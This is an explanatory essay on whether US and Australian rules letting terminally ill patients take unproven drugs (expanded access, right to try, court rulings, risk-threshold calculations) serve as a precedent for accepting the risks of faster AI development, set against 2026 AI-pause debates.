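# Drug rules for dying patients as a precedent for accepting AI risk

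## What is the argument from dying patients?

Drug regulators normally keep a new medicine off the market until its maker has shown, in trials on people, that it works and that its benefits outweigh its harms. They relax this rule for people with fatal illnesses. In the United States, a dying patient can sometimes take a drug that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not approved, and the agency approves some drugs for serious diseases on weaker evidence than it would accept for other drugs. The argument from dying patients extends this practice to artificial intelligence. Some people with little time left hope that AI far more capable than today's will cure them, and they would accept considerable danger to get it sooner. The argument is that society should respect this preference about AI because it respects similar preferences about drugs.

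Rachel Reising carries the gene for Huntington's disease, an incurable disorder that gradually takes away movement, speech and thought. It killed her grandmother. Her father had watched that decline and ended his own life when he faced it himself. Reising tested positive in 2025, according to RealClearHealth's *Open Letter to President Trump and Congress* (2026), which she signed with two mothers of children who have other fatal diseases. She wants American patients to get AMT-130, an experimental gene therapy, without further delay. In the Washington Examiner's *Americans with terminal diseases won’t survive more FDA delays* (2026), she wrote that people who know a disease will kill them would much rather gamble on a promising therapy than face "the risk of doing nothing".

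Doctors cannot yet say how large that risk is, or how much hope is justified. Surgeons deliver AMT-130 once, directly into the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, where it is meant to silence the gene behind the disease. uniQure (2026), the company that makes it, describes a US trial in which 16 of 26 patients got the therapy at the start and 10 had a sham operation, and a European study that treated 13 more. The company's main evidence compares treated patients after three years with the records of similar untreated people in a database. The FDA found the results insufficient in March 2026, but by June uniQure was preparing to file for approval. Bell (2026), in *UniQure to file gene therapy for approval, reflecting major shifts at FDA*, connected the reversal with the departure of two senior officials. In the autumn the therapy missed its main target at four years, according to Nexithon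 Technologies' *uniQure's Huntington's Gene Therapy Reaches the FDA on a Missed Endpoint* (2026). The FDA has still accepted the application, and HDBuzz's *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD* gives 1 May 2027 as the target date for a decision. Doctors therefore don't know whether the brain surgery Reising is asking for would help her.

Josh Cason made the corresponding demand about AI during an earlier round of calls for a moratorium on its development. He asked on Twitter for a show of hands from people who have a terminal illness, or love someone who does, and who think AI could greatly speed up medicine. Such a person, he wrote, "doesn't have til Christmas" to wait. *The costs of caution*, an essay from the blog Planned Obsolescence, quoted him and took the objection seriously. About 150,000 people die every day. According to the essay, if AI systems could do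 everything that human scientists do, the world would have hundreds of millions of superb biomedical researchers instead of tens of thousands, and a cure for cancer that one might have expected in 2200 could arrive within years. The writer had grandparents in their nineties and thought faster AI might be their best chance at more than a few more years, but still wanted to slow down because the risk of an unrecoverable catastrophe seemed too high. A reader who had thought about the question while his wife was dying agreed. Two people prove little about what the dying and their families want, but they show that someone can fully appreciate Cason's point and still reject his conclusion.

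### The argument in four steps

1. Regulators let dying patients accept risks from unproven drugs that they refuse to let other people accept.
2. They do so because these patients have little to lose and because they consent.
3. Some people stand in the same position towards advanced AI: without it they will die soon, and it might save them.
4. So decisions about AI should respect these people's appetite for risk, as decisions about drugs do.

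Step 1 is a claim about law and practice. It depends on what ways patients have to get unproven drugs, and on how far regulators can justifiably lower the standard of proof for a whole group of patients, many of whom would not have volunteered to take the risk.

Step 2, which explains the practice, can fail in more ways. It needs an account of why a dying person might rationally accept a risk that others refuse. It also assumes that real patients want to take such risks and understand them. And some risky treatments endanger people other than the patient, so the patient's consent may not be enough to justify them, even in the case of drugs.

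Whether step 3 is true depends on how well the comparison fits AI. Proponents draw the comparison in different ways. Bostrom (2026), for example, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, likens building AI far beyond human ability to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Step 3 probably applies to fewer people than it seems to, because faster AI can save only someone who would live to see the cure under fast development but die before it under slow development. A patient who will not live until Christmas will most likely die either way, but someone like Reising, whose disease usually takes years to kill, could well be among those saved by faster development.

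Step 4 raises the hardest questions: whether people can consent to a risk that falls on everyone and, if they cannot, how much a dying person's willingness to take that risk should count in a collective decision. The main objection to the whole argument applies to this step. A patient who takes an unproven drug mostly risks her own life, but an AI catastrophe (human extinction or a comparable irreversible disaster) would also harm billions of people who are not dying and never agreed to the risk. The consent that helps justify the drug rules in step 2 is therefore missing for almost everyone who would be harmed.

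Two terms mark this difference. A self-regarding risk is one whose harm falls on the person who chooses it. An imposed risk is one whose harm can fall on people who did not choose it. Readers of *The costs of caution* worked through the contrast with an aeroplane. One asked who would board if half the engineers who built it gave a 10% chance that everybody on board dies. Another answered that almost nobody would take that chance for a trip to some random country, but that many might for a trip to a world without disease or scarcity, and then conceded the real trouble: "everyone is forced to board the plane". (A third pointed out that the ticket buys only a chance of reaching utopia, which makes the bargain worse.)

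A defender of Cason can reply that a moratorium is compulsory too. People who die of cancer during a pause did not vote for it, and some of them would have accepted the risk from AI. This reply correctly shows that the decision about AI has to be collective, unlike a decision about one patient's drug, because neither speed nor delay lets each person choose individually. But it does not show that the collective decision should favor speed.

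### Why the bar for drugs is normally high

A company that wants to sell a new drug usually takes it through three phases of trials. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to find a safe dose and the worst side effects. In phase 2, they give it to up to a few hundred patients with the disease and look for early signs that it works. Phase 3 includes several hundred to several thousand patients, and researchers usually assign them at random to the new drug or to a comparison treatment, which may be a placebo. Random assignment makes the two groups alike in everything except the drug. uniQure's application for AMT-130 rests on combined phase 1 and 2 studies, with no phase 3 trial.

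A regulator can err by approving a useless or harmful drug or by rejecting a good one. For the same evidence, a stricter standard makes the first error less common and the second more common. More evidence can reduce both, but gathering it takes years, and a late approval is as bad as a rejection for a patient who dies in that time.

Regulators have good reasons to lean towards strictness in ordinary cases. Most drugs that enter human trials fail, so a regulator who approved them all would mostly be approving failures. A drug for a common complaint may reach millions of people who would have been fine without it. Doctors and patients can seldom tell for themselves whether a drug works, since people get better and worse for many reasons. Once a drug is on sale, patients have little reason to join a trial in which they might get a placebo.

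Regulators may also be cautious to protect their agency from blame. Journalists can find and name the victims of a bad approval, but people who die for lack of a good drug rarely know that it existed. Some do know or suspect it. A terminal cancer patient writing for the Federation of American Scientists argued that the FDA's excessive caution costs lives, "including in the near future, my own".

Fatal illness changes the relative weight of two errors, approving a bad drug and delaying a good one. In ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement, most patients live less than five years after diagnosis and no approved therapy halts the decline. An article in The Fulcrum concludes that the risk calculation here "inverts", so that waiting does more harm than going ahead. That is too strong as a general rule, and the article itself applies it only when early clinical signals are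 strong. A useless drug still harms a dying patient, perhaps through expense, side effects or the loss of some of the few good months left. The case for leniency is that this loss is much smaller than it would be for a healthy person, which justifies lowering the standard for approval but not removing it.

Both errors have counterparts in AI. A government could allow a system that goes on to cause a catastrophe, or hold back one that would have cured diseases. But the medical precedent is less one-sided than Cason's appeal suggests. Another reader of *The costs of caution* observed that medicine already accepts that some people will get a treatment a few years too late, because going faster would be riskier. The exceptions for dying patients are part of a system that is cautious by default. Regulators can also limit the damage from a mistaken approval by pulling the drug from the market,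 whereas nobody could undo an extinction caused by AI.

### What "risk appetite" runs together

Risk appetite is how large a chance of a very bad outcome a person will accept for a given hope of gain. Suppose a surgeon warns that an operation kills half the people who have it, and three people agree to it. The first is a woman with six months to live, who would lose six months at most if it killed her. The second is a healthy man with a minor complaint who enjoys taking big risks. The third thinks the surgeon is exaggerating and puts the chance of death at one in fifty. All three make the same choice, but the woman agrees because of what she stands to lose, the healthy man because of his attitude to risk, and the third because of his beliefs about the odds.

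Real patients' boldness comes from a mix of situation, attitude and beliefs. Sid Sijbrandij, co-founder of the software company GitLab, learned in 2022, at 43, that he had a bone cancer in his spine. When it came back after treatment, his oncologist had nothing left to recommend. In *From “default dead” to living the future of cancer care*, he repeats his remark that he would "rather die from a treatment than from my disease", and calls this an extreme position. Much of his boldness came from his situation, since he had run out of standard treatments and was young and fit enough to gain decades. He says the calculation would differ if he were old and frail. Taken literally, his remark also expresses an attitude, since it ranks one way of dying above another. His beliefs mattered too. Before he took a personalized cancer vaccine, his team judged from earlier vaccine data that the danger was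 low, though they had little evidence that it would help. He has had no detectable disease for over a year, but he took several treatments at once and cannot say which of them worked.

Only the first component, what a person stands to lose, fits the reason given in step 2. Drug rules make exceptions for the gravely ill, but not for thrill-seekers or optimists. A healthy thirty-year-old who would risk the world on AI may be as willing to take risks as anyone with cancer, but the precedent doesn't support his case. Even Cason's show of hands includes both the dying and those who love them. A healthy mother with a dying child has a great deal to gain from a cure, but in a catastrophe she could also lose her own life and perhaps other children.

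Much of the disagreement over AI probably comes from different beliefs about the odds. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, told investors in 2026 that AI could cure cancer within a decade. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reported that doctors and the German politician Karl Lauterbach called this timeline impossible. In the Center for Humane Technology's *Why superintelligence won't cure cancer*, Emilia Javorsky, who trained as a physician and has lost people to cancer, complains that people repeat the promise without examining it. One common doubt is that a shortage of researchers isn't all that holds medicine back, since human trials and manufacturing take time however clever the drug's designer is. In the discussion of *The costs of caution*, a defender of the optimistic view replied that even with years of trials, AI might bring a cure forward from 2200 to 2040.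 That would be an enormous gain for humanity, but it would come too late for a patient who will die by 2030.

Forecasts of harm vary just as much. A cautious person may want AI faster because he thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely. Other people can respect his preferences and still think his forecast is wrong.

### The policy setting in late 2026

The dispute has now led to bills in Congress. In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had asked Washington to back an international framework able to slow development, and that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had spoken of discussing the "need" to slow down. Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of AI companies in August about a pause. In September Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills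 all humans "within the next decade" above 10%. His colleague Samuel Marks said that developers continue partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe they are racing less responsible rivals, Common Dreams reported. The same month Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Abdul El-Sayed, then a candidate for the US Senate, had proposed a federal AI agency modelled on the FDA, but by September, according to Common Dreams, he thought that too weak and backed a pause. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, the central requirement of drug regulation, for advanced AI models. It was not law in early December, when Transformer described it in "The strongest AI bills yet". Opponents of a pause argue that it would harm the sick. The Cato Institute (2026) warned in August that halting AI development would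 stop medical breakthroughs, and cited an AI tool that helps find medicines for rare diseases.

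## Which rules let dying patients take unproven drugs?

Most people who take an unproven drug get it by joining a trial. Many dying patients can't join one because it is full, it is too far away, or they are too ill to meet its entry rules. American law gives them two other routes. Expanded access, often called compassionate use, requires the FDA's permission, while right to try does not. Under either route, the company that makes the drug can refuse to provide it.

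### Expanded access

Suppose Rachel Reising's doctor wanted to give her AMT-130 before the FDA decides whether to approve it. The Code of Federal Regulations sets the tests for expanded access. The FDA must find that the patient has a serious or immediately life-threatening disease and no comparable alternative, that the potential benefit justifies the potential risks, and that those risks are "not unreasonable in the context of the disease". It must also find that supplying the drug will not "interfere with the initiation, conduct, or completion of clinical investigations" that could support its approval. The doctor must separately judge that the drug probably endangers the patient no more than the disease does.

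The doctor's test comes closest to supporting the argument from dying patients. If a drug kills one in five people who take it, no doctor could pass it for a patient with mild asthma, but a doctor might pass it for a patient whose cancer will almost certainly kill her this year. The danger of the disease limits how dangerous the drug can be. That limit is the same for a timid patient and a bold one with the same cancer, though the timid one can decline a drug that falls below it.

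The FDA requires more evidence about a drug when more people will take it. For one patient, the application must show that the drug is reasonably safe at the proposed dose, which ordinarily takes about as much data as researchers would need to start testing it in people. A phase 1 trial need not be finished. For a group of intermediate size, the FDA also wants early clinical evidence that the drug works, or at least that it has a plausible effect on the body. For widespread use in a serious disease, it normally expects phase 3 data or compelling phase 2 results, though it can accept less if the disease is likely to kill within months. Accepting less evidence for worse diseases helps the argument about AI, but requiring more evidence when more people are exposed does not, since an AI catastrophe would affect everyone.

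An ethics board, a committee that reviews research on people, must also approve the treatment. The patient gives informed consent under the same federal rules that protect trial volunteers. The doctor reports side effects to the company, and the FDA gets a written summary when treatment ends. According to *Expanded Access and Right to Try* (Bodie 2021), a report for Congress, the FDA estimates that a newer form takes the doctor 45 minutes to complete, down from eight hours, and one member of the ethics board can now approve a single patient's treatment. In an emergency, an FDA official can authorize treatment by telephone, with the written application due within 15 working days.

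### Right to try

The Goldwater Institute, a free-market think tank in Arizona, wanted patients to be able to skip the FDA. It circulated a model bill, and by the spring of 2018 forty states had passed right-to-try laws. Lawyers questioned whether a state could waive a federal requirement, and supporters pressed Congress to act as well.

The U.S. Congress's *Right to Try Act of 2017* (2018) created the federal route to unproven drugs. The patient must have a life-threatening disease, and a doctor must certify that she has exhausted approved treatments and cannot join a trial of the drug. The drug must have completed a phase 1 trial, and the FDA must not have approved it for any use. The company must still be developing the drug and must have either an application for approval on file or a trial under way meant to show effectiveness. A drug whose trials the FDA has put on hold does not qualify.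 AMT-130 probably qualifies, since the FDA has accepted an application for it.

"Life-threatening" covers more people than "dying". The FDA wanted Congress to limit the law to terminal illness, and its then commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, pointed out that patients can manage many life-threatening conditions. Diabetes and heart disease are examples. Bodie warns that people with chronic conditions could take extreme risks even though existing treatments would give them a normal lifespan. The requirement to have exhausted approved treatments should exclude most of them, but it relies on one doctor's certificate.

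The Act does not require approval from the FDA or an ethics board. The company or the doctor can refuse. The patient must consent in writing, but Congress did not define informed consent and exempted these treatments from the federal rules that define it. The patient also gives up most legal remedies, because a manufacturer that complies with the Act is not liable for harm from the drug, and a doctor is liable only for gross negligence, reckless or willful misconduct, or an intentional wrong. Nobody is liable for refusing. Expanded access does not include these protections from liability.

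Once a year the company must tell the FDA how many doses it supplied, how many patients it treated and for what, and which serious side effects it knows of. The FDA publishes only the number of drugs involved. Congress also barred the agency from counting a patient's bad outcome against the drug when deciding whether to approve it, unless the outcome is critical to judging safety or the company asks the FDA to use it. That should reassure companies, but regulators may learn less from a patient's death than they could.

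### How many patients use these routes?

The FDA authorized 17,806 of 17,964 single-patient requests (99%) in fiscal years 2019 to 2023, according to its *Expanded Access (Compassionate Use) Submission Data*. More than half of the requests came in fiscal 2020, probably because of the pandemic, since most that year were emergency requests to the FDA center that regulates vaccines and blood products. Excluding that year, the FDA authorized 98.7%.

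Right to try has a much thinner record. The FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary* lists 21 drugs that companies supplied under the Act: 12 between May 2018 and the end of 2022, four in 2023 and five in 2024. These figures can't be compared directly with the expanded-access ones, because one drug can go to many patients and the FDA has not published the number of patients. Still, there is no evidence for President Trump's claim that the law has saved thousands of lives. FactCheck.org's *No Evidence for Trump's Right to Try Claim* (2026) reports that the White House offered no support for it when asked, and quotes Holly Fernandez Lynch, a medical ethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, on "a handful of reported cases".

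The 99% figure also leaves out patients whom companies turned away earlier. The FDA cannot compel a company to supply a drug, so a request is of little use until the company has agreed. Nobody knows how many patients are turned away, since companies don't have to disclose it. The FDA can also require changes to a treatment plan before it agrees, and it sometimes refuses. The FDA's *Expanded Access (Compassionate Use) Submission Data Archive* describes a large batch of requests for one biological product in fiscal 2018, for which the agency judged the risks unreasonable or knew too little to judge them. From 2019 to 2023, the FDA center that handles gene therapies such as AMT-130 authorized 690 of 736 non-emergency requests for individual patients, or 94%.

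### Why companies refuse

Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, told FactCheck.org that companies are "more likely to say no than the FDA, by far". A company in early trials may refuse because it has made only enough of the drug for the trials. Helping individual patients would also take staff time away from getting the drug approved, and the company may fear lawsuits. Patients outside trials are often very ill, and if one of them dies, the company may not be able to show that the disease, not the drug, was the cause. Some companies still worry that side effects under expanded access could prevent an approval, although the FDA has said it knows of no case in which they did.

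Josh Hardy's case brought the problem to national attention in March 2014. Josh, a seven-year-old with cancer, had developed an infection after a bone marrow transplant, and his doctors could not control it. They thought an experimental antiviral might help. The FDA could allow its use, but the manufacturer, Chimerix, declined to provide it. Its chief executive argued that the company would have to treat other patients on the same terms, and that it must not slow down an approval that would help hundreds or thousands. "Who are we to make this decision?" he asked. Chimerix reversed its decision within days, and Josh got the drug and later went home. The chief executive still had a point about fairness, because publicity is a poor way to choose who gets a scarce drug.

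Right to try removes the FDA's veto but does little about these problems. Its liability shield and its limits on the use of bad outcomes address two of the companies' fears, but the law can't give them more of the drug or more staff. Many companies also don't want to avoid the FDA. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, surveyed 29 manufacturers for a 2019 report that Bodie summarizes. Of the 23 that had published a policy, 19 would consider individual requests, and 13 of those required a regulator to review them. Alison Bateman-House, who co-chairs a group at New York University on access to unapproved drugs, gave FactCheck.org the likely reason. A company that needs the FDA's approval to sell its drug has no incentive to go around the agency. The company also benefits from the review, because FDA staff can see confidential data from other trials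 and treatments and may know of a danger that the patient's doctor does not.

Supporters of right to try can accept these figures and still object to having to ask for permission. The Goldwater Institute's *Congress Introduces Right to Try for Individualized Treatments Act* (2026) praises a route to gene-based therapies "without having to beg the government for permission". On this view, making dying adults ask is insulting even if nearly all of them get permission. The position is coherent, but it is about dignity and has little bearing on how many patients get treated.

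Jeffrey Singer, a senior fellow at the libertarian Cato Institute, supported the 2018 law and now says that it failed. Singer (2026), in *Patients Have a Right To Try. Why Can't They Use It?*, argues that patients should decide which risks are acceptable, rather than regulators. He would take away the FDA's power to block treatments and let independent organizations publish competing assessments of them, much as certifiers do for other products. He would not force companies to supply drugs. Ending the FDA's power to block treatments would remove one obstacle, since companies now avoid anything that might endanger their approval. But it would not help a company that has too little of the drug, and seriously ill patients would have to choose between rival certifiers.

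Singer and Bateman-House agree that the right-to-try campaign helped by making patients and doctors aware of expanded access. Bateman-House adds that those who benefited were asking for something "they had had access to all along". Single-patient requests for expanded access averaged about 1,200 a year from fiscal 2010 to 2015 and reached almost 2,300 in 2023. The rise is consistent with greater awareness, although many doctors may also have learned how to apply during the pandemic.

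Australia leaves more of the decision to doctors than the United States does. Under its Special Access Scheme, a doctor can prescribe an unapproved medicine without the regulator's advance approval if the patient is likely to die within months, or to die prematurely without early treatment. The patient must give informed consent, and the doctor must notify the regulator within 28 days. For other patients, the doctor needs advance approval unless the medicine has an established history of use. As in the United States, the manufacturer can still refuse to supply the medicine.

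### Treatments made for one person

A treatment designed for a single patient's genes can't qualify under the 2018 Act, because nobody can run a phase 1 trial in dozens of people of a drug that fits only one. Expanded access is more flexible. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with a gene-editing therapy built to correct his own mutation, which the FDA authorized as a single-patient case.

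Supporters of right to try want a route that does not depend on the FDA's flexibility. Seventeen states have laws on individualized treatments and 41 have the original kind, according to a statement by congressional sponsors in Rossmann (2026), *Biggs Introduces Right to Try Bill*. The FDA published draft guidance on such therapies in February 2026, but the sponsors object that the agency could withdraw it. In June, Senator Ron Johnson introduced the *Right to Try for Individualized Treatments Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), and two House Republicans introduced a companion bill.

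The bill would loosen the conditions. It has no phase 1 requirement for individualized treatments. Patients with a severely debilitating illness would qualify, as well as those with a life-threatening one. All patients would need only to have "considered" approved treatments, whereas the 2018 Act requires them to have exhausted those treatments. But the bill is more specific about consent. The consent form would have to explain the approved treatments, identify the proposed one and describe its possible outcomes, and the patient would have to agree that existing treatments are unlikely to prolong or improve her life. The treatment would have to come from a manufacturer operating within a facility that has formally promised the federal government to protect research subjects. The manufacturer could still refuse to provide it. As drafted, the bill does not extend the 2018 Act's annual reporting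 duty to these treatments, which seems a mistake because they are the ones doctors know least about.

Dropping the early safety trial makes sense when such a trial is impossible. But the bill covers any drug "based on an analysis of the patient's unique genomic profile", which, read broadly, might include drugs chosen for a mutation that thousands of people share. Researchers could test those drugs in ordinary trials. Congress could exclude them by limiting the exception to drugs that no other patient could use.

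### Is it a right or a permission?

In the 2018 Right to Try Act, the Senate states that the Act does not "establish a positive right to any party or individual". American courts have also repeatedly refused to find such a right in the law or the Constitution.

In the 1970s, terminally ill cancer patients sued for access to laetrile, a substance made from apricot pits that had no proven benefit, arguing that the law's safety requirement did not apply to them. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *United States v. Rutherford* (1979). "For the terminally ill, as for anyone else", it held, a drug is unsafe if the possibility of benefit does not offset its potential to kill or injure. The Court also noted that entrepreneurs had long sold worthless cures to desperate people. It rejected only the idea that safety stops mattering once someone is dying, so the ruling leaves room for leniency.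 The Court decided what Congress had meant in the drug laws, not whether the patients had a constitutional right to the drug. An appeals court rejected that constitutional claim the following year.

The Abigail Alliance, which a father founded after his daughter, who had cancer, tried and failed to get an experimental drug, made a narrower demand. It sought access only for terminally ill patients with no approved options left, and only to drugs that had passed phase 1. In 2006 a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, agreed that the Constitution protects such access. The full court reversed that decision in *Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs v. von Eschenbach* (2007), by a vote that SCOTUSblog reported as 8 to 2. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

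The result depended largely on how the judges described the right. For courts to recognize a right that the Constitution does not mention, it must be "deeply rooted in this Nation's history and tradition". The Alliance argued that until 1962 the government had left doctors and patients to judge whether a drug works. Judge Thomas Griffith, writing for the majority, answered that American governments had regulated dangerous drugs since a Virginia act of 1736. He also wrote that a drug that has passed phase 1 has not been shown to be safe outside a closely watched trial. Pfizer had recently abandoned a heart drug, torcetrapib, after a trial of more than 15,000 people in which patients who took it died at a higher rate than those on placebo. Griffith added that a lack of old regulation proves little, since speed limits are also recent and nobody thinks drivers have a constitutional right to ignore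 them.

Judge Judith Rogers argued in dissent that the majority should have asked whether tradition protects people's right to try to save their own lives, a right she found throughout the common law. In her view, the majority had confused whether such a right exists with whether the government has good enough reasons to limit it. Under her approach, the FDA would have had to justify its restrictions, but the agency could still have won. Even a victory for the Alliance would have bound only the government, since the Alliance never showed that patients could force a company to provide a drug.

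The law professor Eugene Volokh offered the most ambitious defense of the patients' claim in *Medical Self-Defense, Prohibited Experimental Therapies, and Payment for Organs* (Volokh, 2007). He notes that the law lets people kill an attacker to save their own lives, and that the Supreme Court's abortion decisions allowed a woman to end even a late pregnancy that threatened her life. He argues that it would be strange to let her save herself only when the procedure kills a viable fetus, so a patient whose tumor threatens her life should be equally free to have a doctor put chemicals into her body to destroy it. In his view, the government need not pay for the treatment, but it should need a very good reason to prevent it.

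The Alliance made a similar argument in court, and the majority rejected it. Griffith wrote that self-defense covers reasonable force that is necessary to stop an attack, and that nobody can know an unproven drug is necessary before the trials are over. Only about 5% of cancer drugs that enter trials win approval. This is a good answer to the claim that the FDA is withholding a cure. It is a weaker answer to Volokh's underlying point, because the law lets a victim fight back even if she will probably lose. His constitutional argument has weakened since the Supreme Court overruled its main abortion decisions in 2022. But he also argued that legislatures should respect medical self-defense even if courts would not enforce it, and that argument does not depend on those decisions.

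A person acting in self-defense may use force against her attacker, but the law gives her no general license to endanger bystanders. A patient who takes a risky drug stays within that limit if the drug endangers only her. Someone who invoked self-defense to justify a risk of AI catastrophe would be claiming much more than Volokh does.

Under this precedent, an American patient may take an unproven drug if a company is willing to supply it, a doctor is willing to give it, and the drug meets conditions that the FDA or Congress has set. Congress can widen or narrow this permission. Nobody is required to provide the drug, but that would matter little for AI, which several companies are eager to supply. The conditions matter more, because a patient's willingness to take a risk has never been enough to satisfy them.

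## Why might a dying person rationally accept a risk that others refuse?

A dying patient's willingness to take risks can be reasonable, even though the law doesn't defer to it. Suppose a treatment will either cure a woman with a fatal illness or kill her at once. Whether she should take it depends on how likely it is to kill her, how long she would live without it, and how long she would live if it worked. The two lifespans determine her acceptable-risk threshold, the highest probability of death at which she would still prefer the treatment to going without it.

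### Calculating the threshold

Let L0 be the number of years she can expect without the treatment, and L1 the number she can expect if it succeeds. If the treatment kills her with probability p, she has a 1 − p chance of getting L1 years, so on average she can expect (1 − p) × L1 years. Someone who values every year equally should accept the treatment if this average is greater than L0. That is true whenever p is below

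p* = 1 − L0/L1

Suppose the woman has half a year left and would live 20 years if the treatment worked. Her threshold is 1 − 0.5/20, or 97.5%. She would gain on average by accepting even a 95% risk of death, because a 5% chance of 20 years is worth one year on average, twice what she has now. A healthy man with 40 years left who could gain one more has a threshold of 1 − 40/41, or 2.4%. If he accepted a 5% risk of death, he would give up two years on average to gain less than one.

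The man and the woman differ in both what they could lose and what they could gain, but the difference in losses matters more. If the man could gain 19.5 years, as the woman can, his threshold would rise to only 33%. If the woman could gain just one year, hers would still be 67%. The difference in losses accounts for about 65 of the 95 percentage points between their thresholds, and the difference in gains accounts for about 30. Attitudes to risk account for none, since the formula assumes that both value every year equally.

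### When extra years count for less

Most people probably don't value every year equally. Bostrom, who applies the same formula to AI, points out that few people would accept a coin flip that doubles their remaining life on heads and kills them on tails. Under the formula, the flip breaks even. People who refuse presumably care more about the years they already expect than about the same number added at the end.

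Economists describe such preferences with a utility function, which assigns a value to each possible length of life. A simple example is the square root of the number of years, which makes four years worth only twice as much as one. The threshold then becomes 1 − √L0/√L1. With this function, nobody of any age should accept more than a 29% risk of death to double their remaining life, so the coin flip is a bad bet.

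| Who takes the gamble | Years without it | Years if it succeeds | Threshold, all years equal | Threshold, square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dying woman | 0.5 | 20 | 97.5% | 84% |
| Dying woman who could gain only one year | 0.5 | 1.5 | 67% | 42% |
| Healthy man who could gain 19.5 years | 40 | 59.5 | 33% | 18% |
| Healthy man | 40 | 41 | 2.4% | 1.2% |

Valuing years by their square root makes both people more cautious, but the gap between the risks they would accept is still very large. Only a very strange attitude to risk could produce such a gap. Even if the healthy man liked risk so much that he valued years by their square, he would accept only a 4.8% chance of death for his extra year. To accept the woman's 97.5%, he would have to value 41 years forty times as much as 40. A dying person can therefore be more cautious than most people and still be right to accept a risk that horrifies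 others.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that a treatment either works or kills. A drug can also do nothing, leaving the patient with the time she already had. If the woman values all years equally, she should accept a drug that is less than 39 times as likely to kill her as to cure her. With a 2% chance of a cure, she could accept up to a 78% chance of death. The healthy man, offered a 2% chance of his extra year, should accept no more than a 0.05% chance of death.

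The formula also counts a year in pain as equal to a year in good health. Health economists correct for this with another gamble, called the standard gamble. As *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures* describes it, a person chooses between staying in a state of poor health and taking a treatment that either restores perfect health or kills at once. If she would accept at most a 30% risk of death, a year in that state counts as 0.7 of a healthy year.

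Pain from the disease raises the threshold because it makes the remaining time worth less. If pain halves the value of the woman's last six months, her threshold rises from 97.5% to almost 99%. Side effects lower the threshold, and they matter most when the possible gain is small. If a drug could extend her life only from six months to a year, her threshold would be 50%. It would fall to 17% if side effects made that year worth only 60% as much as a year without them.

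An early death may also be worse for her than the number of lost months suggests. She may want those months to say goodbye, settle her affairs or see a grandchild born. If her last half-year matters to her as much as five ordinary years, her threshold falls from 97.5% to 75%. That is still very high, but it would rule out many gambles that are worth taking under the simple formula.

People don't always choose according to what they say they value. In *Decisional needs of patients with recurrent high-grade glioma and their families*, which concerns an aggressive brain cancer, participants said when asked directly that they valued quality of life above living longer. But hope strongly influenced their decisions, and some thought that refusing surgery meant refusing life. They may have changed their minds when they faced the actual choice, or they may never have seen refusing as an option.

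### The value of life near its end

In *The Value of Life Near its End and Terminal Care*, Becker, Murphy and Philipson (2007) set out to explain heavy spending on treatment in the last months of life as a rational choice, though many observers think it irrational because it often adds very little time. They argue that the usual estimates of the value of a year of life do not apply near death, because a dying person will soon have no use for her money and so gives up little by spending it. They also stress the importance of keeping hope alive and argue that a poor quality of life does little to reduce the value of living longer. Some of their conclusions change when people decide in advance, such as when buying insurance.

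Barbara Fischer, Harry Telser and Peter Zweifel later tested predictions from this theory by asking people to make hypothetical choices. According to the blog Healthcare Economist, the results supported four of the five predictions, and the researchers lacked the wealth data to test the other.

Both this theory and the threshold formula assume that a dying person has little to lose. But the claim about quality of life is more convincing for money than for risk. If she can't use her savings after death, she might reasonably spend them on a bad month as readily as on a good one. When she risks her life, she could lose the time she has left, so how much risk she should accept depends on how good that time is.

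### Do dying people like long shots?

The reasons so far don't depend on a dying person enjoying gambling, but some evidence suggests that many patients do prefer long shots, even when these offer no extra time on average. *How Cancer Patients Value Hope* (Lakdawalla, Romley and colleagues, 2012) compared "hopeful gambles" with "safe bets". The researchers' staff interviewed 150 cancer patients face to face, according to HealthWorks Collective. Patients with breast cancer or advanced melanoma got a scenario about their own disease, and the researchers randomly divided patients with other cancers between the two scenarios.

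In the breast cancer scenario, the safe treatment gave exactly 18 months of life. With the gamble, half of patients would live 13 months or less, 40% between 13 and 48 months, and 10% 48 months or more. The melanoma scenario offered a choice between exactly two years of life and a treatment with a one-in-five chance of several years. The researchers told patients that, in each scenario, both treatments had the same average survival. According to Healio's *Survey* (2012), 77% of patients chose the gamble, including 83% of those given the breast cancer scenario and about 70% of those given the melanoma scenario.

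Lakdawalla suggested in Medical Xpress' *Cancer patients prefer risky treatments with larger rewards to 'safe bets'* (2012) that patients with a short time to live may have less to lose, but that can't be the whole explanation. If two treatments offer the same average survival, someone who values every year equally should be indifferent between them, and someone who values survival by the square root of its length should choose the safe one. If patients understood the question, most of them must have liked the spread of outcomes itself.

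A dying person's attitude to risk may have changed with their health. In *Risk Preferences Over Health*, Mulligan, Baid and colleagues (2024) estimated how a representative sample of Americans value different levels of health. People sought risk when their health was below 0.485 on a scale from 0 to 1, avoided it above that point, and avoided it most at perfect health. The estimates concern quality of life, not length, but they suggest that ordinary people would take gambles in very poor health that they would refuse when well.

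Patients may also have understood the question differently from the researchers. Peasgood, Mukuria and colleagues (2022), in *Should we consider including a value for ‘hope’ as an additional benefit*, point out that nobody could check the average, because the scenario did not say how much longer than 48 months the luckiest patients would live. Suppose the unlucky half live 8 months on average, the middle group 23 and the lucky tenth 48. The overall average is then 18 months, as the researchers intended. But a patient who imagined the lucky tenth living ten years would be choosing between 18 months and a gamble averaging about 25, so she could choose the gamble without liking risk at all.

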